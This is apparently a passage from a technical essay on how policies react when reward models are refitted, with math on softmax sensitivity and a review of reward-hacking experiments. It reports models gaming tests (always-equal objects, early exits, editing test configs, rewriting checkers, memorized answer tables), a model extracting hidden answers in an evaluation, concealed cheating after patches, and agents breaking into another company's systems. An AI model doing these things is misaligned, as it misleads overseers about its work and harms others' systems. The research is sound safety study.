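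### Do real scores pile up at cutoffs?

If people knew the rules and responded perfectly, data from real cutoffs should show spikes with gaps just below them. Jagadeesan and colleagues collect several cases from earlier studies, and most show neither.

Lenders commonly used a FICO credit score of 620, on a scale from 300 to 850, as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, so American borrowers had a reason to reach it. Yet the scores in a 2003 dataset cover the full range, and their distribution looks continuous. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge that lenders may have used different cutoffs or looked at other information, either of which would make a spike at 620 less distinct. Still, the data don't fit a population of borrowers who game their scores perfectly to meet a single cutoff of 620.

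The review site Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, and the displayed rating can noticeably affect how many customers come. An owner just below a rounding threshold could gain half a star with a few fake reviews. Anderson and Magruder found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at those thresholds. Owners can easily understand the rounding rule, but they cannot control the genuine reviews that also count toward their average.

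People can know a decision rule's exact formula and still respond to it noisily, as a field experiment in Kenya showed. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated those used for digital credit and paid participants if it guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the weights in the formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see the weights often changed it in the wrong direction.

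New York's high school exit exams did produce a jump. Before 2012, scores bunched just above the cutoffs that mattered to students and schools. Dee and colleagues traced this to teachers, who raised scores to just above the line while grading. Reforms then removed most of their opportunity to do this, and the jump disappeared. Students still had strong reasons to pass, but they couldn't control their scores by studying as precisely as a teacher could by adding the two points someone was missing. This is the most informative of the cases because it shows the same kind of exam with and without a responder who has precise control.

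The jump may instead come from the institution using the model. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that scored students in grades 6 to 9 using more than 40 features. Schools received a list twice a year of students marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). A tiny difference in score could therefore change a student's colour and perhaps the help they got.

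Farina and Perdomo cite *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) for the jump in graduation rates at the risk cutoff. Treating that jump as settled would be unwise. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did, so it is unclear what help a red label led to. The jump is also not the main subject of the Wisconsin study, which mainly addresses whether individual predictions add much where inequality largely determines who drops out.

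Even if the jump is real, its effect on ε depends on how many students are near the cutoff. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* gives a formula for an equivalent case, a bank's loan cutoff. If getting a loan changes the chance of repayment by λ, and the density of applicants at any score is at most B, then the sensitivity to the cutoff is at most λB. Likewise, if help raised a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, and moving the cutoff put 1% of students on the other side of it, the outcome would change for about one student in 2,000.

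The New York bunching is also limited evidence. It shows that teachers moved scores to the pass mark, but not how far the whole distribution would have moved if the state had raised that mark by a point, which is what ε measures. If students' unaltered scores were well spread out, the distribution might have moved only a little. The cases suggest that people produce visible jumps when they know the rule and can set the outcome exactly. For the distribution map itself to jump, many of them would also have to be only just able to reach the cutoff at the same moment.

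## Why does sensitivity grow with optimization strength?

How sharply a policy reacts to a change in its reward model depends on how hard its developer optimizes it. A standard way to model a responder of adjustable strength gives each action *a* the probability

π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(κ s(a)).

Here p(a) is the probability of the action before any optimization, s(a) is the score the proxy gives it, and κ is the inverse temperature. At κ = 0 the responder ignores the scores. As κ grows, it takes the top-scoring action more often. Only the product of κ and the score matters, so a refit that doubles every score has the same effect as doubling κ.

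Language-model training often aims at a policy of this form. Developers usually penalize the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for the policy that best balances score against this penalty. It matches the formula above, with κ equal to 1 divided by the penalty's coefficient, so the penalty caps κ.

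### From scores to behaviour

Suppose a refit adds h(a) to the score of each action. Imagine making the change gradually, with scores s + t·h as t runs from 0 to 1. The weight on action *a* then grows at the relative rate κh(a). The probabilities must still add up to 1, so the average growth rate has to be subtracted, and the probability of *a* grows at the relative rate κ(h(a) − E[h]). For any quantity g that depends on the action, such as the number of citations in an answer, this gives

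dE[g]/dt = κ · Cov(g, h).

The covariance is large when the refit raises the scores of actions with high g and lowers the scores of actions with low g. It is zero if the responder always takes the same action, because then neither g nor h varies.

To bound the whole shift, let g be 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is at most ½. If the refit changes no score by more than δ, the standard deviation of h is at most δ. A covariance can't exceed the product of the standard deviations, so the probability of the event changes at a rate of at most κδ/2. Since t runs from 0 to 1, the total change is also at most κδ/2. This holds for every event, so it bounds the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event.

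Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a slightly sharper version. They studied how far rounding errors can change a language model's output when different programs run the same weights. Their limit is tanh(κr/4), where r is the difference between the largest and smallest change in score. Some two-action cases reach this limit exactly, and it never exceeds κδ/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the factor of ½ also holds for a family of other distances, where earlier work usually assumed a factor of 1.

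The chatbot that chooses between citations (0.90) and flattery (0.89) reaches Wu and Xu's limit when a refit lowers the citation score by 0.02. If the two habits were equally common before optimization and the chatbot has no other options, the share of citations falls from 52% to 48% at κ = 10, from 73% to 27% at κ = 100, and from over 99.99% to under 0.01% at κ = 1,000.

A stronger optimizer can react less to a given refit. If citations had scored 0.95, the same refit would have left them ahead, at 0.93. The policy with κ = 1,000 would have kept producing citations as before, while the policy with κ = 10 would have shifted by about five percentage points. A high κ concentrates the reaction in a band of scores roughly 1/κ wide around the tie, where a small change in score shifts the policy sharply. But ε is a worst case over all pairs of models, so one tie that refitting could reach is enough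 to raise it.

We need two more constants to turn κδ/2 into a limit on ε. If a unit change in the reward model's parameters changes any score by at most M, and no two outputs are more than D apart, then ε is at most κMD/2. This limit rises with κ, but whether the actual sensitivity also rises depends on whether ties exist and how different the tied actions are.

The same ceiling matters when the model being refitted is an agent. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) retrain one agent in a simulated grid world while a second agent responds to it by softmax, the rule given above. Their theorem guarantees convergence if a penalty on the retrained agent is large enough. The required penalty is proportional to the sensitivity of the agent's surroundings and rises steeply with how far ahead the agent plans. Extending the horizon from about ten steps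 to about 100 multiplies it by 10,000, though this condition is sufficient rather than necessary and probably loose.

### A shortcut and an honest answer

The smallest example of the whole loop has two actions. A chatbot can answer plainly, which always scores ½, or take a shortcut and open with a compliment to the user. The proxy's score for the compliment is θ, so the policy uses it with probability

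q = σ(κ(θ − ½)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the S-shaped logistic function. Reviewers like the compliment when it is rare and tire of it as it spreads, so that their average rating of it is 1 − q. Refitting by squared error sets θ to that average.

The logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is ¼, so a small change in θ changes q, and with it the ratings, by at most κ/4 times as much. The loss has β = γ, so the contraction factor is κ/4 too, and the theorem applies as long as κ is below 4. Starting from θ = 0.6:

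| κ | Sensitivity | First four refits | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 | settles at 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.40, 0.60 | settles at 0.5, very slowly |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.38, 0.65, 0.32, 0.71 | alternates between 0.14 and 0.86 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.31, 0.82, 0.07, 0.97 | alternates between 0.02 and 0.98 |

At κ = 2 the error halves each round. At κ = 4, halving it once takes more than 100 refits. At κ = 8 the chatbot alternates between complimenting almost everybody and almost nobody from one round to the next. When κ is infinite, which is the threshold example of Perdomo and colleagues, the policy uses the compliment always or never, depending on which side of ½ the score falls, and the score alternates between 0 and 1 with each refit.

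The loop stops converging exactly where the guarantee stops applying, but only because the response is steepest at the stable point, ½. If plain answers scored 0.9 and κ were 4.5, the sensitivity would be 1.125, which is over the limit, but refits would still converge, to about 0.71.

The direction of the feedback also matters. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) studies softmax responders whose scores depend linearly on their own behaviour. Repeated response converges from every starting point if κ times the strength of the feedback is below 2. The strength counts only score changes that can affect the probabilities, which excludes, for instance, adding the same amount to every score. In the compliment example the strength is ½, which again gives κ < 4. The older condition that Wang improves on would guarantee convergence only for κ < 1.

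In Wang's own two-action example, an action scores higher the more the responder uses it. Past the limit, the single stable outcome splits into several, and the starting point determines which one the loop reaches. If reviewers came to like compliments more as compliments became common, so that refitting set θ to q, the sensitivity would still be κ/4. But at κ = 8, a start at 0.6 would settle near 0.98 and a start at 0.4 near 0.02. The developer would then lose a predictable result by exceeding the bound, but the loop would still converge.

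The alternating version also depends on an unused shortcut regaining its score. In every second round at κ = 8, the policy hardly uses the compliment, yet refitting still learns accurately how reviewers would rate it. In practice there may be few or no ratings to learn from. A reward model that kept its old low score for compliments would stop the cycle, because returning to them would not raise the policy's reward. Old exploits can return more easily when refitting uses only the latest data than when it keeps old comparisons in the pool, as Christiano and colleagues did.

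### More drafts and cheaper changes

Developers can also optimize without setting any κ. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n drafts and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose 1% of drafts contain an exploit that outscores everything else. The chance of picking an exploit is 1% with one draft, 10% with ten, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. If a refit then pushes the exploit's score below all the others, that chance drops to 0.01% or less for any n above 1, so the refit changes it more when there are more drafts.

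Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is a softmax responder with κ = n − 1, apart from a correction for repeated drafts. The score is the logarithm of a draft's quantile, the fraction of the reference model's drafts that the draft equals or beats. A larger n therefore magnifies errors in the quantile. With 101 drafts, overstating a draft's quantile by 1% multiplies its weight by about 2.7. Strength also compounds when best-of-n is run on a policy that already imitates best-of-n, which gives the equivalent of n² drafts from the original model.

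However, best-of-n depends only on ranks, so the limit of κδ/2 applies to changes in the log quantile rather than in the scores, and a tiny change in scores can reverse a ranking. If citations and flattery are equally common and each has one fixed score, best-of-2 yields the higher-scoring habit 75% of the time. When flattery's score rises from just below that of citations to just above it, flattery's share jumps from 25% to 75%, however small the rise. So even best-of-2, the weakest form of best-of-n, has no finite sensitivity to scores in this case, although its jump is only half as large as a perfect optimizer's.

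When scores vary continuously, the winner changes only if the refit closes the gap between the best two drafts. If the scores of n drafts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/(n + 1), so sensitivity grows roughly in proportion to n. With bell-shaped scores, the gap narrows much more slowly, from 0.54 standard deviations at ten drafts to 0.36 at 100, so ten times as many drafts make the policy perhaps one and a half times as sensitive. A reward model is therefore more worrying if its scores bunch up near a maximum.

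The number of drafts also overstates how far the policy moves in other respects. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses a known upper bound on the KL divergence from the original model, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 at ten drafts and 3.6 at 100. A result about κ also doesn't automatically apply to n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the KL-penalized policy in a suitable limit, but *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that the two can differ at a fixed n. In its example with three possible outputs, they differ substantially until n is about 50.

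Strength can also mean that changes take less effort. When the effort is c times the square of the change, sensitivity is proportional to 1/c. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* finds that a sensitivity of L multiplies the amount of data needed for reliable prediction sets (ranges of answers that contain the true one with a stated probability) by about 1/(1 − L)². If an easier method of manipulation halves c and so raises L from 0.45 to 0.9, the factor goes from about 3 to 100.

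With the same quadratic cost, lowering the cost makes the average choice more sensitive to θ, but raising κ does not. Suppose the responder chooses a number x by softmax, with score θx − cx² and no prior preference among numbers. Its choices then form a bell curve centred on θ/(2c), with variance 1/(2κc). By the covariance formula, the average choice moves by κ times that variance for each unit of θ, which is 1/(2c) because κ cancels. A stronger optimizer's choices only cluster more tightly around the average.

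This is an exception to the claim that optimization strength raises sensitivity, because the options form a smooth scale with one peak, and the peak moves gradually as θ changes. A jump requires at least two peaks with worse options in between, as when an answer that half flatters and half cites scores lower than one that only flatters or only cites.

### Many prompts, many tipping points

Unlike the two-action chatbot, which treats every user alike, a real policy answers many kinds of prompt. For some prompts, a plain answer is easy to write well and scores highly, so the compliment must also score highly before the policy chooses it. A prompt's *tipping point* is the value of θ at which the policy switches between the two.

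If tipping points are spread evenly over a range of width w, the overall sensitivity is at most 1/w, however large κ is. On any one prompt, q rises from 0 to 1 as θ increases, and a higher κ only makes that rise happen over a narrower range of θ. Averaged over prompts, the slope at any θ is at most the total rise, 1, times the density of tipping points, 1/w. Density limits a loan cutoff's effect for the same reason.

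If the optimizer is infinitely strong and the tipping points are spread evenly from −0.5 to 1.5 (so w = 2), the policy always uses the compliment on a quarter of prompts and never uses it on another quarter. The rest switch one by one as θ rises from 0 to 1. The sensitivity is ½, and the refits halve the distance to the stable point each round, as they did with a single prompt at κ = 2. With w = 1, the refits would be at the boundary of convergence, alternating between 0.6 and 0.4, for example, in swings of constant size.

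Wu and Xu's experiments happen to show this averaging in a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 prompts. They looked at the model's top-ranked next token, which is what a responder with infinite κ would choose. Running the prompts in batches of 50 instead of singly changed the score of the most affected token by 0.28 on average, and the top token changed on 1.0% of prompts. Switching to a different implementation of one operation changed the most affected token's score by 2.08 on average, and the top token changed on 8.0% of prompts. Both results are about 4% of prompts per unit of score change, and the switches were concentrated on prompts where the two leading tokens had nearly tied. A responder that jumps on each prompt can therefore evidently move gradually overall. However, there are only two comparisons, and rounding errors push different prompts in different directions,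 while a refitted reward model may push them all the same way.

The protection disappears if the tipping points coincide, which depends on the kind of exploit the policy has found. An exploit that replaces the honest answer has to outscore it, and the honest answer's score varies from prompt to prompt, so the tipping points are spread out. But some exploits can be added to any answer, such as a closing sentence that the reward model overrates by the same amount everywhere. The policy adds this sentence to every answer if the bonus is positive and to none if it is negative, so every prompt tips at the same value, w is 0, and only κ limits the sensitivity.

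An exploit that works on only some prompts can still break the bound. If a tenth of prompts share one tipping point and κ is 100, they alone contribute a sensitivity of 100/4 × 0.1 = 2.5. But their number limits how far the loop swings. Suppose those prompts tip at ½ and the other nine tenths have tipping points spread evenly from −0.5 to 1.5. Refits then alternate between about 0.41 and 0.59, which is far narrower than the swing between 0.02 and 0.98 that a single prompt produced at κ = 8. We can therefore predict little about how widely a loop will swing from knowing that ε is above the limit.

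### What does a more capable model change?

People who say that capable optimizers will break the bound tend to treat capability as a higher κ, which may be right for a policy that gets more training steps or more drafts against the same reward model. But κ can only reweight what the base model already produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when the KL penalty vanishes, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model supports. If the reference model would never write a fake test result that fools the reward model, raising κ will not produce one.

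A more capable base model may write outputs that a weaker one wouldn't, which enlarges the set of actions. The sensitivity limit of κδ/2 doesn't depend on the number of actions, so adding more doesn't raise it. More actions can still raise the sensitivity itself by creating ties. A chatbot that can only answer plainly does the same thing whatever score the proxy gives to compliments, so its sensitivity is 0. Once it can also give compliments, its sensitivity is κ/4. Each further exploit gives the policy another option to switch to when a refit lowers the score of the current one, and the switch moves the data further if the new exploit produces very different outputs. New actions can also make the response smoother if they fill the gap between two old ones and leave a single peak.

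Greater capability can also mean a better grasp of what people want, which may reduce sensitivity. A model that understands the task better can write better honest answers, and these score higher if the reward model recognizes them. The higher score is necessary, because a policy trained only on the proxy's score is still rewarded for shortcuts, even if it can tell that people would object. Suppose the plain, honest answer scores 1.2 in the compliment example, above any score that refitting ever gives the compliment. Sensitivity is 1.1 at κ = 8, still over the limit, but falls to 0.35 at κ = 20 and about 0.01 at κ = 40. Because the two scores never tie, stronger optimization only makes the policy choose the honest answer more consistently.

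## Do AI systems exploit proxies more abruptly as they become more capable?

Several well-known experiments on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy without doing the intended task, found sudden changes. A larger network or a few dozen more training steps turned a mostly honest policy into an exploitative one. But these experiments changed the optimizer and kept the proxy fixed, whereas ε measures how far behaviour moves when the proxy changes and the optimizer doesn't. The results therefore don't show that capable optimizers break the convergence theorem's bound.

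A *capability jump* is a sudden change in an optimizer's behaviour as the optimizer gets stronger and the proxy stays fixed. A *jump in the distribution map* is a sudden change in behaviour when the proxy changes slightly and the optimizer's strength stays the same.

Abrupt change with capability and high sensitivity to refitting can each occur without the other. Suppose only models above a certain size can fake a test result, and the reward model scores the fake at 0.95 and honest work at 0.80. Behaviour changes suddenly at that size, but a refit that moves scores by 0.02 changes almost nothing in a strongly optimized model above or below it. Now suppose the earlier chatbot's two habits, citations and flattery, are equally common before optimization and both score 0.90. In the softmax model, stronger optimization leaves the mixture at half and half, so behaviour doesn't change with capability.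 But a refit that lowers the citation score by 0.02 cuts the share of citations to 45% at κ = 10 and to 12% at κ = 100.

The two jumps can coincide when optimization amplifies an exploit that the model already produces occasionally. Midway through the shift, the policy uses both the exploit and its original behaviour, and small changes in score have a large effect. Once the policy mostly uses the exploit, such changes have little effect again.

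### Sharp falls in small simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, others replaced a goal with a different measure, such as using average velocity instead of commute time, and one measured traffic on only part of the road.

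They then increased the size of the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude. True reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Four of these falls were sharp, three in traffic and one in the COVID simulation. In one traffic case, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and its proxy was average velocity. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped them on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway kept their speed and the few on the ramp never got onto the highway.

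The insulin agent declined without a sharp transition. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, which the proxy rewarded, but they used more insulin and made treatment more expensive. In Riverraid, larger networks rewarded for surviving with little shooting flew better and passed more checkpoints, so the true score generally rose too.

Pan and colleagues also tried three other measures of capability, each in one simulation. More precise control of acceleration lowered true reward in the traffic simulation, more infection testing lowered it slightly in the COVID simulation, and longer training eventually lowered it in Riverraid. The Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, and larger networks had not lowered true reward under that proxy. Whether a proxy looks safe can therefore depend on which kind of capability the experimenter increases.

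These results imply little about ε. The proxy score rose quickly at each sharp fall in true reward, which suggests that the new behaviour scored clearly higher on the proxy than the old one. If so, a small change to the proxy would barely change the larger network's behaviour. Networks close to the threshold might be more sensitive, but Pan and colleagues didn't train them on slightly altered proxies.

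True reward can also fall sharply without a large change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by measuring how far each policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. In the COVID simulation, a detector that averaged this distance over time scored 60%, where guessing would score 50%, while one that used the range between the smallest and largest distances scored 88%. The harmful policies probably differed a lot at a few moments and little the rest of the time. The Wasserstein distance in the theorem is also an average, so it could miss this kind of change.

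### Smooth curves for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found much more gradual changes in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score.

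Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, with α describing the initial gain and β the damage from overoptimization. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Neither curve drops suddenly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 drafts well.

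The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments instead of a gold score and reports that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit.

Plotting results against d could hide a capability jump. If a policy abruptly switched behaviour, d would jump too, and the plot would show a gap between two points instead of a sharp drop. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew fairly steadily. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated d from the number of drafts, so it rises smoothly whatever the policy does.

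Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy therefore didn't exploit the proxy earlier or more severely, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. They didn't think these models were powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that stronger ones might not follow the same pattern.

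Gao and colleagues also varied the proxy while keeping the policy's size fixed, which is closer to what the theorem covers. As the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the fitted constants changed smoothly or stayed about the same. But these were large changes of proxy, and the experiment compared gold scores, not outputs. Two reward models could lead a policy to very different answers that are equally good.

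Later best-of-n experiments were less regular. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes proxies trained on different datasets with four random seeds. The true reward fell as soon as the number of drafts increased under some proxies, but under others it fell or stayed flat over low and middling numbers and then suddenly rose. More optimization can therefore abruptly improve the true reward.

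### How suddenly does hacking begin during training?

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, examined the onset of exploitation more closely by training a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with a flawed set of tests as the proxy. A program could pass these tests without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to everything, quitting before a test could fail, or tampering with a test configuration file. A separate, complete set of tests measured whether programs actually solved the problems.

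Real success peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the proxy score rose to 86%. The hack rate, the share of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed almost all the complete ones, reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. It was 40% by step 180 and levelled off near 65%.

That is a fast change after a long quiet period, but Beigi and colleagues found that the knowledge behind it built up more slowly. At each stage of training, they showed the model a set of hacked programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it exploited them. The share of programs for which the model answered all three questions well passed 35% about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Some versions of the model that hacked less than 5% of the time already did well on these questions, and 20 steps later they hacked 37% of the time on average.

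The onset of cheating also depends on how a model was trained before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checks the answer, so a model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the check. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Several of these models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached cheating rates of 80–90% during training. Llama3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

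In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. Three small models started cheating later when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. This fits the softmax formula, which multiplies an action's probability before optimization by a factor that grows with its score. Given the same score advantage, an exploit that starts at 1.2% of a model's outputs needs about a third as much optimization to reach 50% as one that starts at 0.0001%. A sudden onset may therefore be better evidence about the starting model than about how it would react to a refit.

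### Do stronger coding agents hack less?

Stronger models exploited the tests less in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 programming tasks. *SpecBench* asked coding agents to build systems ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run visible tests, which checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked combinations of the same features, all of which the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. Exploitation is measured by the reward-hacking gap, which is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

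Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller, but even the strongest had one. The gap grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

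Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and call it a "coarse proxy" for capability. MMLU doesn't test whether a model can keep a 50,000-line program consistent. The models ran inside different coding tools, so a difference attributed to the model may come partly from the tool. Claude Code, running a frontier model, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search methods tried.

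The gap between visible and hidden test scores also includes unintentional failures. Deliberate exploits were rare, and agents more often wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share the information they needed. Stronger models may have smaller gaps mainly because they are better programmers, even though these visible tests gave nearly the same score to genuine programs and programs that only appeared to work.

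More search steps didn't help agents in the way a stronger model did. The gap never disappeared, and the worst cases often became worse. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. After 10 steps, the share of tasks where the program ran faster in isolation was 26 percentage points higher than the share where it sped up full training workloads. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points. So greater capability can shrink the gap if it comes from a better model, or widen it if it comes from letting the same model optimize for longer.

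The newest models still cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

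If cheating counts as failure, the estimated horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR scored the same runs under different rules, and changing the rule multiplied its estimate by more than 20. Because the model's behaviour was the same under both rules, this increase is not evidence of extreme sensitivity to the proxy. To learn about ε, METR would have had to train the model under each rule and compare the resulting behaviour.

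In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation's designers had not expected this, which suggests that designers can underestimate what agents will try. We can't tell from the incident whether a slightly different scoring rule would have changed the agents' behavior.

### What happens when the proxy changes?

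*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies the map from rewards to optimal policies, which is the map relevant to ε. The highest total reward a policy can earn changes smoothly with the reward function. If the policy plans about ten steps ahead, altering every reward by at most 0.01 changes that total by at most about 0.1. But the optimal policy can change completely when two actions tie, so a developer who watches only the reward could miss the change.

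Xu interprets several earlier findings as such jumps, including cases where models switched from open to concealed cheating after developers patched a reward. He also reports supporting evidence from perturbation experiments on models trained with several rewards. The theory doesn't show how often real refits cross a tie. A patch that penalizes cheating is also a fairly large change, so even a mildly sensitive policy might respond to it.

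Beigi and colleagues changed the proxy under controlled conditions. They copied their coding model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40%, and continued training the copies under different rewards. For three of the copies, they patched two of the three exploits and left one open. After 60 more steps, the open exploit accounted for 85–91% of hacks in each copy, and the copies used it at rates of 61%, 54% and 49%. They behaved much like the chatbot that switches to flattery after a correction to its citations.

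The experiment shows that one starting policy can end up with very different exploits under different proxies, but it doesn't reveal the ratio that defines ε. Each patch removed all the reward for an exploit, so policies with low and high sensitivity would both have stopped using it. The switch also took tens of training steps, so the data would have changed more gradually between refits if a developer had refitted the proxy every five steps.

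Zhao and colleagues also improved the proxy by adding visible tests that combined features, but the effect varied by task. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly moved on several others. The changes to the proxy were again large, and the researchers measured the gap, not the distance between the resulting programs.

One case can illustrate what a tie between two programs would look like. An agent building a C compiler wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE, the search program, selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

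Suppose the developers had scored programs on both sets of tests, giving the hidden ones a weight w. The table would have scored 97(1 − w), and the genuine compiler 53(1 − w) + 43w. The two are equal at w ≈ 0.51. Raising w from 0 to 0.50 wouldn't have changed AIDE's choice, but raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 would have replaced the table with a working compiler. The switch from compiler to table happened at w = 0, far from this tie, so observing it gives no warning of where the tie is. (The calculation allows only these two programs. An agent that could see the hidden tests might have memorized those too.)

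### An experiment that would measure the jump

A direct test would train copies of one policy, with identical settings, against a series of slightly different proxies. Two successive refits of a reward model provide a realistic starting point. The experimenter could blend their scores, giving the newer model a weight t of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 or 1, train a policy against each blend, and measure how far the policies' outputs differ on the same prompts, relative to the change in t. Repeating this with more training steps, and then with a more capable base model, would show whether sensitivity rises with either change. Converting the results into the theorem's ε would also require the distance between the two reward models' parameters.

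Training is random, so two policies trained on the same reward model will differ. If that difference is 0.05, comparing policies whose proxies are 0.01 apart could give an apparent sensitivity of 5 even if the change in proxy had no effect. Each blend therefore needs several training runs, and the experimenter has to compare the differences between blends with the differences between runs on the same blend.

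The objector expects outputs to change more steeply with t as optimization gets stronger, until they switch almost at once. The experimenter should record each prompt separately as well as the total, because if prompts switch at different values of t, the total can change smoothly even when each prompt switches abruptly. Since ε is a worst case, testing a few convenient blends could also miss the ties. Testing refits that lower the score of the exploit the policy currently relies on is more likely to reveal them.

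A best-of-n version of the test takes less compute because it needs no policy training. The experimenter generates 1,000 drafts for each prompt, scores the same drafts with every blend, and counts how often the top-scoring draft changes from one blend to the next when choosing among 10, 100 or all 1,000 drafts. Using the same drafts each time removes most of the randomness, but it limits the test to exploits that the base model already produces.

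For coding models, the experimenter could adapt Beigi and colleagues' setup by patching an exploit on a random 1%, 5% or 20% of problems instead of all of them. The experiment would need to start from both a fresh model and one that has already learned the exploit, because the same proxy can produce different behaviour after the same number of steps, depending on what the policy has learned before. When Beigi and colleagues trained a copy of their hacking model on the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

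## Can KL penalties, entropy bonuses and trust regions enforce the bound?

Developers choose how hard to optimize a policy, which gives them some control over how sharply it changes after a refit. In language-model training, they usually do this with a KL penalty. A large enough penalty provably keeps the policy's sensitivity to refits, ε, within the convergence theorem's bound, but it may also leave the policy almost untrained.

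### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose training maximizes the average score minus τ times the KL divergence from a reference policy p:

E_π[s(a)] − τ·KL(π‖p).

Let π* be the softmax policy with κ = 1/τ. Its probabilities are p(a)·exp(s(a)/τ)/Z, where Z makes them add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives s(a) = τ log(π*(a)/p(a)) + τ log Z, and substituting this for the score turns the objective into

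τ log Z − τ·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*.

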